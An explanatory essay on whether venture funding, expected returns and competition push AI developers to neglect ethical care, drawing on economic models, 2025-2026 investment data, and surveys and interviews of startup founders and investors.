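# How competition and investors' expected returns shape which AI systems get built

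## What is the claim about AI developers and their funders, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work such as translating text, recognising faces, writing software or predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Companies build most of the best-known ones, but universities, governments, charities and individuals build them too. Most of the money for staff, data and computing power comes from investors and firms that expect to make a profit.

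A common worry is that this arrangement favours systems whose makers paid little attention to the effects on other people. Nobody has to want that result for it to come about. The argument has four steps:

1. Very many people and organisations develop AI systems.
2. Investors and firms put their money into the projects with the highest expected returns.
3. Ethical care costs something, and neither buyers nor investors pay that cost back.
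4. So careless systems come to make up more and more of what developers build.

The fourth step should follow from the other three, though it needs a further assumption about how practices spread from one firm to another.

### Where each step could fail

The number of developers matters because a few companies can agree on a standard and a regulator can inspect them all, but neither is easy with thousands of developers. Many products, however, run on a model that another company trained. If those products behave mainly as the underlying model does, a few model makers determine how most systems behave, and the first step would be true but nearly irrelevant.

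The second step relies on expected return, the sum of an investment's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A startup with a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $100 million, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected payoff of $10 million, so an investor who goes by expected return will prefer it to a certain $5 million. This step would fail if much of the money came from funders with other aims, such as governments or charities, or if investors regularly turned down profitable projects on ethical grounds.

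The third step assumes that care costs money and that nobody repays the cost. Suppose the startup sells banks a tool for screening loan applications, and a proper check for unfair refusals costs $1 million. The check pays for itself if it raises the startup's chance of success by more than one percentage point, since one percent of $100 million is $1 million. It might well do that if banks fear lawsuits and ask for evidence of fairness, but it won't if they don't ask or can't tell a good check from a bad one. The step would therefore fail if careful products sold better, if investors paid more for careful firms, or if the check's cost were too small to matter much.

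There are two general reasons to expect that the cost goes unpaid. One is what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit to people outside a deal that its price doesn't reflect. When the startup sells its tool to a bank, an applicant whom the tool wrongly refuses has no part in the sale and no way to pay the startup for a better tool. The bank bears some of the cost, since it loses the interest on a good loan, but the applicant may lose a house. Earnings can also understate the good that a product does. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators have historically kept only about 3 percent of the total social return on major technologies. Expected returns are therefore a poor guide to social value, since they can overstate or understate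 it, and the worry about careless AI concerns only overstatement.

The other reason is a race, a contest in which arriving before rivals brings a larger reward. In an ordinary market, three months of extra testing means three months of wages and delayed sales for the startup. In a race, the delay may also let a rival sign up the large banks first. If that lowers the startup's chance of success from 10 percent to 7 percent, its expected payoff falls by $3 million, on top of the cost of the tests. This puts pressure on developers to cut safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power they devote to preventing harm instead of to speed or capability. The pressure is weak where customers switch suppliers easily, because a developer that comes second then loses little. It also weakens under a common rule, a limit or duty that binds all competitors at once, because they all lose the same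 three months.

Even if the first three steps hold, the share of careless developers will grow only through selection, in which practices that earn more become more common because other firms copy them or investors fund them more heavily. No developer has to change their mind or prefer harm, but developers must differ in how careful they are, that difference must affect their earnings, and new firms must resemble the ones that did well. If a startup's success depends mostly on luck, timing or its sales staff, the firms that others imitate will be about as careful as the rest.

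Selection can also be slow. If a field starts evenly split between careful and careless firms, and the number of careless firms grows by 20 percent a year while the number of careful ones grows by 15 percent, careless firms make up about 60 percent of the field after ten years. The number of careful firms has also quadrupled by then, so counting only those firms would hide their falling share. Counting only careless firms can mislead too, because their number can rise while their share falls. The fourth step is about the share, so the most direct evidence for or against it is how that share changes over time. If the share of developers who check for harm holds steady or rises while investors put in large sums, then either one of the earlier steps is wrong or something else, such as law or professional habit, is stronger than selection.

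### Two meanings of "ethically unaware"

People who make this argument often speak of AI that is blind or indifferent to ethics, which can mean two things. It can mean that the people who built the system gave no attention to its ethical effects, or that the system has nothing in it to take account of those effects while it runs. In the four steps, "careless" refers to the builders' inattention.

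A team can take care to make a loan-screening tool fair without giving the tool any way to detect an unfair result or respond to one. Suppose a team at a bank spends four months on such a tool. The team compares how often it wrongly refuses men and women, drops the applicant's postcode from the inputs because a postcode can stand in for race, and gives everyone who is refused a way to reach a human loan officer. The tool the team finally installs is a fixed formula that adds up points for income, debts and past payments.

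Now suppose that two founders build a rival tool in a weekend. It sends each application to a general-purpose language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and asks for a yes or a no. The founders never consider whom the tool might hurt. But the company behind the model trained it to refuse some discriminatory requests, so if a clerk tells the tool to reject everyone of a certain religion, it may well refuse. The founders' product therefore has some ethical safeguards, even though they did nothing to add them.

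The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Interviews with startup founders can show how much thought went into their products, but not how the products behave. Tests of a model's answers don't show how much thought went into a product, since a model can do well on them and still end up in a product that someone put together without thought. It is also harder for outsiders to see how a product was made than how it behaves. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 models released in 2025 that the research organisation Epoch AI judged notable came out without their training code, which makes it harder for other researchers to check how the developers worked.

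A program that sorts recipes may be ethically unaware in both senses and still harm no one. The four-step argument is worrying only for systems that can do damage. Counting careless systems without considering what they are for would therefore overstate the problem.

### How many developers are there?

The most detailed counts come from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. In its yearly report, *Octoverse* (2025), GitHub counted about 200,000 people contributing to AI projects in August 2025, up from 68,000 in January 2024. It also found 1.13 million public repositories (each holds the code for one project) that import a toolkit for connecting to a language model, including more than 693,000 created in the previous twelve months. Just over a million people had contributed to these repositories, so the monthly figure leaves out many occasional contributors.

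These numbers are too high in one way, because a repository isn't the same as a product. Stanford HAI, using GitHub data, found about 5.58 million AI projects on the site in 2025, but only 206,880 had ten or more "stars", which users give to projects that interest them. Most of the rest were personal or experimental. (GitHub's own total was 4.3 million, presumably because it used a different cut-off date or a different test of what makes a project AI-related.) The numbers are also too low, because the count of toolkits covers only public repositories, and 81.5 percent of all contributions on GitHub in 2025 went into private ones, where companies do much of their daily work. Stanford HAI's figures also omit Gitee and GitCode, which many Chinese developers use instead.

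Hugging Face (2026), which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and data, reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. These totals are also a poor measure of how many people build something that others rely on, because many of the models are small alterations of other people's and some users may only download models.

Counts of companies are smaller and more relevant to the argument. Stanford HAI counted 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025, about 71 percent more than in 2024. Of these, 1,953 were in the United States, and 311 worldwide were generative-AI companies, whose systems produce text, images or other content. The American total for 2013 to 2025 is 8,909, and more than a fifth of those companies were first counted as funded in 2025.

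Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) explains how the data firm Quid counts these companies. Quid searches company descriptions and websites for keywords and keeps the firms that raised more than $1.5 million. This method could include a business that merely advertises its use of AI. It excludes firms that raised less or live on their own revenue, as well as AI teams inside banks, hospitals and shops. The threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, so it has become slightly easier to cross. The count also records companies when they start to receive funding, so it doesn't show how many have since closed. In China, where the count includes only 161 new companies for 2025, state-run funds pay for a good deal of AI that private-investment data doesn't capture.

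Newer figures on activity are available for 2026, but activity has become a poor measure of how many people are involved. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports, from GitHub's latest data, that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of that month's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from 17 percent in March. The true share may be higher, because the figure covers only the agents GitHub can detect (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). One person with several agents can now produce what a team used to, and the number of AI systems may well be growing faster than the number of people who make them. The next update of the company count is due in April 2027.

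Judging by numbers alone, the first step of the argument holds, because thousands of funded companies and hundreds of thousands of active contributors are far too many to meet and negotiate as one group.

### Who builds AI, and who pays them?

Developers work at different layers of the industry, and the money reaches each layer by a different route.

Frontier labs, which train the most capable general models, are few and almost entirely commercial. By Stanford HAI's count, companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities on their own produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together more than 40 percent of the list. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and the list is not exhaustive, but it covers the systems that other developers are most likely to build on. The labs earn money from subscriptions and from selling access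 through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2025 at $16.3 billion. Labs without a rich parent company need outside investors to cover costs on that scale, while Google can draw on the profits of its other businesses.

Makers of open-weight models let anyone download, run and alter the trained parameters (the numbers that determine what a model does). Some frontier labs do this too, including Alibaba and Google, which give some models away and sell access to others. Free downloads bring in no money by themselves, so funding may come from the company's cloud or advertising business, from investors who hope for paid services later, from a state, or from donors, as at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Unlike a lab that only sells access, the maker of an open-weight model can't control what other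 people remove from it after release, including any safeguards, and this difference matters for ethics.

Downstream developers build products on a model that another organisation trained. Examples include Gamma, a startup whose product makes presentations, and the two founders with their weekend loan tool. Until subscriptions can support them, many rely on venture capital, which is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. Others are employees of ordinary businesses and don't appear in any count of AI companies. Their employers fund the work from their own budgets, hoping to lower costs or increase sales.

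Hobbyists work unpaid in their spare time. Some hope for a job or a future customer, but many expect no financial return, and the second step of the argument hardly applies to them. They can still be careless, through haste or inexperience, and nobody is likely to review what they make. Judging by how few GitHub projects get even ten stars, most of their work reaches almost no one. The large headcounts therefore include many people whom investors don't influence, and the argument about expected returns depends on whether it holds for the labs, the funded startups and the businesses that pay for their own AI work.

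## How do expected returns decide which AI projects get money?

Many AI startups get money from venture capital funds, whose managers collect it from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families and use it to buy shares in perhaps twenty or thirty young companies. The managers usually have about ten years to turn those shares into cash and pay it out. Young companies aren't on a stock exchange, so the managers normally get cash only from an "exit", when a company first sells shares to the public or another firm buys it.

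### How a venture fund makes money

Most of a fund's investments lose money or roughly break even, so its result depends on one or two very large successes. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Thirteen fail and return nothing, five return the $5 million, one returns $25 million and one returns $250 million. The fund triples its $100 million. If its best company had also failed, the fund would have got back only $50 million.

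Actual exits are also very lopsided. Companies that went public at $1 billion or more accounted for 81.2 percent of the value of all US exits in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report from a data firm and the American venture capital trade association. Most of that value came from SpaceX, at $1.7 trillion. Many funds will get nothing from SpaceX because they owned no part of it.

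A fund that needs a fiftyfold success has to look for large markets. If $5 million buys a tenth of a company, the company is worth $50 million and must reach $2.5 billion for the stake to grow fifty times. In practice it must reach more, because later investors receive new shares, which shrink everyone else's portion. A loan-screening tool for small credit unions might be useful and profitable, but if the company could never be worth more than $200 million, the stake could at best quadruple, which wouldn't make up for thirteen failures.

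The fund also needs to earn its return quickly. Tripling its money in ten years amounts to 11.6 percent a year, while tripling it in five amounts to 24.6 percent. Startups feel this pressure each time they raise money. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company raising a Series A, usually its first large round, was valued at $83 million, compared with $44 million for other companies. A company with a higher starting valuation has to grow more to give investors the same return. PitchBook-NVCA warn that companies that raised money at high valuations must now show fast growth or accept a lower valuation next time, and that AI companies have especially little time between rounds.

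Some funds can manage with smaller successes. Rick Zullo, who runs the early-stage firm Equal Ventures, says in the same report that a billion-dollar company can transform the results of a firm like his. He also deliberately holds some businesses that grow on their own earnings. But he says that sound but unfashionable companies often end up looking like "zombies" in venture portfolios because later investors don't want them.

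### Two projects compared

Ethical care matters to the fund only if it changes how large a success would be, how likely it is or how soon it would come, so an investor has no reason to prefer a product just because it is careless.

Project A has a 5 percent chance of paying 100 times the stake and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected return is five times the stake (0.05 × 100). Project B has a 60 percent chance of paying 2.5 times the stake, so its expected return is 1.5 times the stake (0.6 × 2.5). B is twelve times as likely to succeed, but an investor who goes by expected return will choose A.

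A fund can offset A's poor odds by holding many such projects. If it holds twenty and their outcomes are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one success, and a single success returns five times the whole fund. Twenty projects like B would very probably make a profit, but 1.5 times the stake after ten years is only about 4.1 percent a year. That is less than the "mid- to high-4%" that J.P. Morgan, writing in *Venture Monitor*, expects from ten-year US government bonds for the rest of 2026. B suits investors who are paid sooner, because the same return after three years comes to about 14.5 percent a year.

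Now suppose A's founders want to delay their product for an ethical review, which would let a rival catch up and cut A's chance of success from 5 percent to 4 percent. The expected return would fall from five times the stake to four, a loss of one fifth. If the same happened to all twenty projects in the fund, the chance that none succeeded would rise from 36 percent to 44 percent.

A is still far more attractive than B with the review, so it could still get funded. But it could lose its funding to another team with the same idea and no plans for a review, since that team can offer investors five times the stake instead of four. Investors also have no financial reason to consider how the review benefits other people. On a stake of $5 million, the review lowers their expected return by $5 million. If it would spare outsiders $8 million in expected harm, society as a whole would gain $3 million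 even though the investors would lose money by it.

Suppose someone charged A for the harm it does to others, and B did no harm. B would win only if the expected charge exceeded 3.5 times the stake, which would reduce A's expected return from 5 times the stake to less than B's 1.5. If A does harm only when it succeeds and reaches many users, the charge in that one case out of twenty would have to exceed 70 times the stake. A moderate charge therefore wouldn't change which project gets the money. It could still change how A's founders build their product, because the review would pay for itself if it lowered the expected charge by more than the stake.

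These results would change if the review raised A's chance of success, as the fairness check on the loan-screening tool might.

### Companies, lenders and governments

A bank that builds a loan-screening tool for its own use compares the cost with the savings or extra sales it expects. It doesn't need a hundredfold return, so a project like B may suit it well. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Stanford HAI, 56 percent of respondents reported savings from using AI in software engineering, and 67 percent reported extra revenue from using it in marketing and sales. A scandal could also damage the bank's existing business, whereas a new startup has little to lose beyond its investors' stake.

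Long shots suit lenders even less, because a lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well the borrower does. To break even on many loans, a lender would have to charge 67 percent interest for projects like B and 1,900 percent for projects like A. Ordinary lenders therefore look for steady income or property they can seize if the borrower fails, such as a data centre's chips. They have much less reason than a venture fund to push a company into a larger market.

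Grants don't have to earn the giver anything. The US government's small-business research programmes give young companies money without taking shares, and a recent renewal extended them through 2031. The renewal also included reforms on commercialisation and security, so the prospect of sales still has some relevance to these grants.

Governments can invest for profit too. The Chinese state set up "guidance funds" to earn a return while serving its strategic priorities. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion in AI companies. Public money can free a project from pressure to sell or go public quickly. It doesn't guarantee that the project will be developed ethically, because a government that wants military strength or a lead over another country may be in as much of a hurry as a venture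 fund.

### How profit can steer innovation the wrong way

Economists distinguish the private return on a project, which goes to the people who paid for it, from the social return, which includes everyone's gains and losses. A gap between the two affects which technologies people develop as well as how much they develop.

Prices reflect some ethical concerns. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) notes that if enough shoppers want eggs from well-treated hens, for example, farmers will supply them. But shoppers can reward only what they know about, and many things that matter to people are not for sale. Korinek also notes that the standard theorem about market efficiency concerns the use of existing resources. It doesn't show that markets choose the right things to invent.

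He argues that profit has several advantages over ethics when the two conflict. A price is a single clear number, while ethical considerations are many and hard to compare. People also have fewer qualms about harming a large, distant group than about harming a neighbour. Because people disagree about ethics, those with the fewest scruples about a profitable project are the most likely to take it up.

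Applied to funding, this last point means that a startup can survive many refusals on ethical grounds if one willing investor has enough money. The argument is stronger for a $5 million round, which thousands of investors could fund, than for a $50 billion one. Korinek offers these as reasons to expect a bias and doesn't measure how often it occurs.

In the mathematical model in *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), scientists choose between two technologies that do similar jobs, such as clean and dirty energy, and work on the one they expect to be more profitable. Expected profit depends partly on market size, input costs and the markup (the amount by which price exceeds production cost). Harm to outsiders doesn't affect the scientists' profit, so too many of them work on the dirty technology. High markups also attract too much effort, and Acemoglu argues that they draw medical research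 towards late-stage cures and away from prevention.

An early bias can also grow. In the simplest version of the model, the number of inventions in a field is proportional to S raised to the power 1/(1 − δ), where S is the number of scientists in the field and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they benefit from working alongside others. Doubling the number of scientists doubles the number of inventions if δ is 0 and quadruples it if δ is 0.5. In the version that runs over time, past advances make further ones in the same field easier, so a neglected technology can fall further behind even if it would have been better for society.

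Acemoglu finds suggestive evidence from industrial automation, health care and energy that such distortions are large. None of these cases measures how much care AI developers take, and the harm from a careless AI product is often harder to price than a tonne of carbon dioxide. The model therefore supports the third step of the argument, that developers aren't paid for taking care, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in AI.

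Acemoglu doesn't want officials to pick technologies, because he thinks firms and scientists are better placed to experiment. He also sees causes other than profit, and suggests that AI researchers give too much prestige to programs that match humans at a task, which draws effort towards replacing workers and away from tools that would help them. Funding from people who didn't care about returns wouldn't remove that bias.

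Competition can misdirect effort even if inventors receive the full social value of their work. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate this with two researchers and two problems, one worth 100 to solve and the other worth 60. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 75 percent chance between them. The expected value of their work is 80 (50 plus 30) if they split up, but 75 if both take the more valuable problem.

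Society does better if the researchers split up, but both will choose the larger problem. The researcher on the smaller problem can expect 30 by staying, or 37.5 (half of 75) by joining the other. The switch adds only 25 to the expected value of work on the larger problem, and the remaining 12.5 comes out of the share of the researcher already working on it. Over many rounds the losses can become much larger, because everyone who loses a race bears the cost of moving to a new problem.

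Some investors describe similar crowding in AI. In *Venture Monitor*, Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures says that many venture capitalists back the "commodity middle", which includes general-purpose AI products and "wrappers" around other companies' models. She also says that the people who invest in funds put their money where capital is already going. Dua raises money by promising to invest elsewhere, so she stands to gain from this view, but it fits the theory.

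If a better test for unfair loan refusals is worth 60 and a faster chatbot is worth 100, crowding into chatbot work could by itself leave too few people working on the test. This gets worse if the test's inventor can't collect the full 60 because much of the benefit goes to applicants who pay nothing. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find in their own model that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and that when they take on difficult ones, they favour those where they can keep more of the social value. Firms can keep little of the value of work that mainly protects outsiders.

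### The case for trusting profit

Profitable work is often useful, since people pay for what they value, and they may get far more value than they pay for. Stanford HAI describe a study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much money they would accept to give up all generative-AI tools for a month. In early 2026 the average was $125 and the median $11.40. The researchers estimated the total annual benefit at $172 billion, up from $112 billion a year earlier and far above estimated US revenue from these tools.

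Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that the social return on innovation is, on average, about twice the private return. On this evidence, investors may be putting too little money into AI overall. Benefits that users don't pay for also affect the comparison between the two projects above. If A does harm worth four times the stake but gives its users unpaid benefits of equal value, its social return equals the return investors expected. Charging for the harm while ignoring the benefits would then lead society to choose the wrong project.

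However, the survey counts only the benefit to users, not the harm to outsiders such as a wrongly refused loan applicant. A high average return also doesn't show that the mix of projects is right. Investors could be spending too little on AI overall and also putting too small a share of that money into careful products.

Investors fund some kinds of safety. According to Stanford HAI, AI companies in cybersecurity and data protection raised $8.4 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $8.0 billion raised by companies making AI agents. AI companies in medicine and pharmaceuticals raised a combined $22.3 billion, although new drugs and many medical devices need long tests before they can go on sale. Investors evidently accept delay when the reward is large enough and the law imposes similar tests on competitors. But buyers of security software mostly want to protect themselves, so the cybersecurity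 figure is weak evidence that investors would fund protection for other people.

### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, 127.5 percent more than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Nearly half went to generative AI. American companies received $285.9 billion, or 83 percent of the world total, including $218 billion for companies in California. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, not counting money from government guidance funds, and British companies received $5.9 billion.

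Of 5,505 investments, 4,464 were for less than $50 million and only 28 were for more than $1 billion, but the large ones raised the average to $66.5 million. The type of business that received the most money, $143.2 billion, was a category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. A firm that audits AI systems for bias could fall into the same category as one that rents out computing power, so the figures can't show how much went to safety research.

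Investment grew much faster in early 2026. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) puts worldwide venture investment in all industries at a record $332.9 billion in the first quarter, including $122 billion for OpenAI, and at $227.4 billion in the second, including $105 billion from ten deals. The total fell to $170.9 billion in the third quarter, but KPMG (2026) still considers that well above historical norms and describes AI as the dominant theme.

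Figures from PitchBook-NVCA for the United States show how much of this growth came from AI and from very large rounds:

| US venture investment | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | $215.2 billion | $319.2 billion | $412.7 billion |
| AI companies | $115.8 billion | $209.0 billion | $355.9 billion |
| AI's share | 54% | 65% | 86% |
| Share in rounds under $100 million | 43.8% | 33.1% | 12.5% |
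| Amount in rounds under $100 million | $94 billion | $106 billion | $51 billion |

Smaller rounds shrank as a share of the total, but not much in dollars. They totaled $51 billion in half a year, close to the pace of 2025, and an estimated 5,674 companies raised venture money for the first time in those six months. Investors put far more into a few big companies, with five receiving $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026).

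AI's share of venture funding has since fallen. A newsletter by Dominguez (2026), *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts it at 82.7 percent of $515.8 billion for the first nine months. If the half-year figures have not been revised, that implies roughly 69 percent in the third quarter alone. Single-quarter totals can also mislead because investors often pay for very large rounds in instalments. For example, the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter included $15 billion that investors had already committed.

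Investors in these largest deals must be counting on a smaller multiple than a hundredfold win, and a better chance of getting it. Anthropic's round valued the company at $965 billion, so a hundredfold gain would make it worth $96.5 trillion, most of a year's output of the world economy. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in *Venture Monitor*, compares such investments to infrastructure finance, with very large cheques, long holding periods and a focus on access to computing power. The need for a rare, enormous success is strongest for young startups, while most of the money now goes to companies that investors already expect to be among the winners.

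## How do AI startups and their engineers weigh ethics against funding?

Young startups depend heavily on outside investors and can rarely afford lawyers or ethics staff, so if the search for returns pushes ethics aside, the effect should be visible in these firms. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans sent a survey to founders and senior executives of 3,790 AI startups between January and March 2021 and received 225 replies, a response rate of 6 percent. The firms that answered were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, and almost 80 percent were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

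### What startups' principles cost them

Bessen and colleagues asked each firm whether it had a set of ethical AI principles. They asked those that did whether they had ever turned down business that conflicted with the principles, dismissed an employee who didn't follow them, or stopped using training data (the examples a system learns from) that didn't fit them. The results cover 160 firms:

| Answer | Firms | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
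|---|---|---|---|
| Has ethical AI principles | 93 | 58% | 100% |
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using certain training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 6% | 11% |

More than half of the firms with principles had made at least one of these sacrifices to follow them. Dropping data can make a product less accurate or delay its release, and turning away a customer costs a young company revenue it may badly need.

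The team later enlarged the survey to 376 replies from 4,593 firms, and almost the same share, 59 percent, reported having principles, according to Impink's *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (2024). *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary of that work by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that 40 percent had never given anything up to follow their policy. This is presumably 40 percent of the firms with a policy, which would fit the earlier result. Some of these firms may never have met a customer or a dataset that conflicted with their principles, and others may have ignored the conflict, but the two groups can't be separated from the survey answers.

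The 58 percent figure may well be too high for AI startups in general, because executives who care about ethics may be more likely to respond. The questionnaire also covered data and privacy law, which limits this problem. But 94 percent of firms didn't reply, so even a modest difference in response rates matters. If firms with principles were twice as likely to respond, their true share would be about 41 percent.

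Bessen and colleagues corrected statistically for the age and location of the firms that replied, but they couldn't correct for how much the firms' leaders cared about ethics. Only 11 of the 160 firms were in California, although most American private AI investment goes to companies there. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the place where pressure from investors may be strongest.

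The firms' answers are also self-reported. Nobody checked what their principles contained, and an executive may credit the principles with a decision the firm would have made anyway, such as dropping a difficult customer.

### Which startups had principles

After adjustment for size and location, startups that worked with another technology company to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles than those that didn't. They were also more likely to have turned down business (by 23 points), dropped data (15 points) or fired someone (10 points). Startups with experience of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped data. Part of the link between GDPR experience and dropping data may come from how experience was measured, since a firm counted as experienced if it had deleted data to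 comply with the law.

The paper suggests that large technology companies may share data only with startups that have principles, to protect themselves from liability, or may teach their partners to adopt principles. Either way, a commercial relationship would encourage care. However, the survey question covered "other technology firms" of any size. In the enlarged survey, 48 percent of startups had a data-sharing relationship, but only 15 percent had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the large companies' influence is less certain than the overall figure suggests.

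*Ethical AI Development* also lists funding from institutional investors (here, professional funds that invest at Series A or later) in its abstract among the things that make firms more likely to have principles, but its tables show that firms with such funding were 25 points *less* likely to have them. The positive result comes from a separate analysis that also considers whether a firm had raised any money by the end of 2019. Among firms that had, those with institutional backers were about 30 points more likely to have principles than those without, but still about 17 points less likely than firms with neither kind of funding.

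Only 11 percent of the firms had institutional funding, so a few different answers could change all of these numbers. The published conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), drops institutional funding from the abstract and keeps the other two factors. The survey is too small to show whether investors encourage ethical principles or cause startups to abandon them.

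The enlarged survey is more favourable to investors. Impink found no link between having an ethics policy and raising money, but startups that had taken ethical actions were more likely to receive further venture funding. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the link was weak for firms that had taken one such action and significant for those with three or more. The researchers argue that anyone can copy a policy from another company's website, while costly actions show investors that a firm is well run.

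The link between ethical actions and funding could reflect growth as much as ethics. A startup that is already doing well can more easily drop data or pay for expert advice. One of the "ethical actions" was hiring a female or minority programmer, and a fast-growing company hires more people of every kind. Still, the link counts against the idea that investors generally punish startups for visible care about ethics.

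### What founders tell investors

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups in fields such as health care, fitness and business analytics. Many valued scientific rigour but found that investors and customers either couldn't judge it or weren't interested. Two recalled presenting the scientific merits of their technology to investors, who dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

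Accuracy figures were a particular problem. One founder said that the company's figure had to be at least 90 percent, and that the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if it had to. Top 3 accuracy measures how often the right answer is among a program's three best guesses, so allowing five guesses raises the score without improving the program.

Another founder used varied data so that the company's models would work in more situations. The models then scored worse than those of competitors who had used more uniform data, and the comparison damaged the company's credibility. For example, suppose a medical tool is right for 95 percent of patients in one group and 80 percent in another. It scores 95 percent if tested only on the first group, but 87.5 percent, below the 90 percent mark, if tested on an equal mix of both. A buyer or investor who looks only at the score will reward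 the less honest test over the more careful one.

The label "AI" worked in a similar way. Thirteen of the entrepreneurs described it as a term with no precise technical meaning that helped impress investors and customers. They disliked competitors who used it loosely, but admitted to doing the same. One explained that junior staff at investment firms are afraid of turning down a company that later makes someone else a billion dollars. But few of the entrepreneurs could point to a specific benefit the label had brought them, so they may have overestimated how much investors cared about it.

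Most of the entrepreneurs said they kept high standards internally, whatever they told outsiders. Winecoff and Watkins relied on their word for this and didn't inspect their products. Even if the claim is true, an exaggerated accuracy figure can do harm, because a clinic that believes the figure may check the tool's answers less carefully.

Some founders could refuse investors' demands, usually because they had another source of money. Five had used crowdfunding, which raises small amounts from many people who have little control over the company. Others relied on sales or grants. Several avoided venture capital because they expected it to bring publicity and deadlines that didn't suit slow, careful development. One had turned down requests from clients and was looking for investors who would accept losing some sales for the sake of the company's values. Another said that investors were so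 keen on AI that "they find you", which gives a founder some choice among them.

This kind of freedom depends on needing little money or being in great demand. A startup that can sell a simple product early may be able to do without venture capital, but one that needs $20 million before its first sale probably can't.

### What investors check

Winecoff and Watkins's interviews predate ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed. A newer survey supports what the founders said about investors' lack of knowledge. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Reframe Venture and two partner organisations questioned 56 venture investors in North America, Europe and elsewhere. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73 percent believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83 percent of those with more than five years'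 experience.

Few of them felt able to act on this belief. Only 14 percent, or about eight people, rated their firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and 27 percent thought they had enough in-house expertise, according to *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by the survey's lead researcher. By comparison, 74 percent felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general.

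If investors believe that careful startups are more profitable but can't tell which startups are careful, they will tend to offer careful and careless ones the same terms. A startup that pays for a fairness check then has less money for everything else and no higher valuation. Careful founders can therefore be at a disadvantage even if investors aren't hostile to ethics.

The 73 percent figure needs some caution because the organisations behind the survey promote responsible AI and offer investors tools for assessing it, so their contacts may be unusually sympathetic. Investors' beliefs about what pays are also weaker evidence than records of which startups they turned down. The low marks that investors gave their own firms are more convincing, since even people interested in the subject admitted that they couldn't do it well. The survey findings don't bear on accuracy claims or the use of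 the word "AI", for which the older interviews remain the main evidence.

*Silicon Shadows* (2023), by the human rights organisations Amnesty International and BHRRC, criticised venture firms for putting profit first and often overlooking risks to human rights. The newer survey suggests that ignorance is also part of the problem, and it is easier to fix than the profit motive if someone with influence over the funds wants to fix it.

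The funds' own backers are the obvious candidates to press them on responsible AI. About half of the 56 investors expected the subject to come up the next time they raised money. In an earlier survey of these backers in the United States and Europe, 75 percent considered the harm that data and AI do to outsiders a significant long-term investment risk (Fehlinger, 2025). But backers may not press funds on this when returns are at stake. At an industry gathering in June 2026, talk of responsible investing had become secondary to resilience, sovereignty and returns (UK Private Capital, 2026).

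### Can an engineer refuse?

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021), Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai argue that most engineers can't risk refusing to build something harmful, even if founders and investors give ethics little weight. In their example, developers discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that correcting it would make the tool perform less well. The developers tell their managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace them.

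A social dilemma is a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because they would lose too much. Here society wants ethical AI, the company wants to make a profit and survive, and the developer wants ethical AI but wants to keep the job more. A developer who alone refuses to build an unethical tool loses the job, and someone else finishes the tool. If every developer refused, the company could not replace them, so refusing would be safe.

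This makes it partly a coordination problem, in which each person would do the right thing if they could count on the others to do the same. Strümke and colleagues therefore propose a compulsory licence, like the one doctors need, for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. Developers who broke the profession's code could lose their licence, so if one refused to break it, an employer would have little hope of finding another who would.

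The argument is based on conversations with developers who approached the authors at conferences. The authors give no data on how often employers replace people who object, and whether an employer can do so depends on several things.

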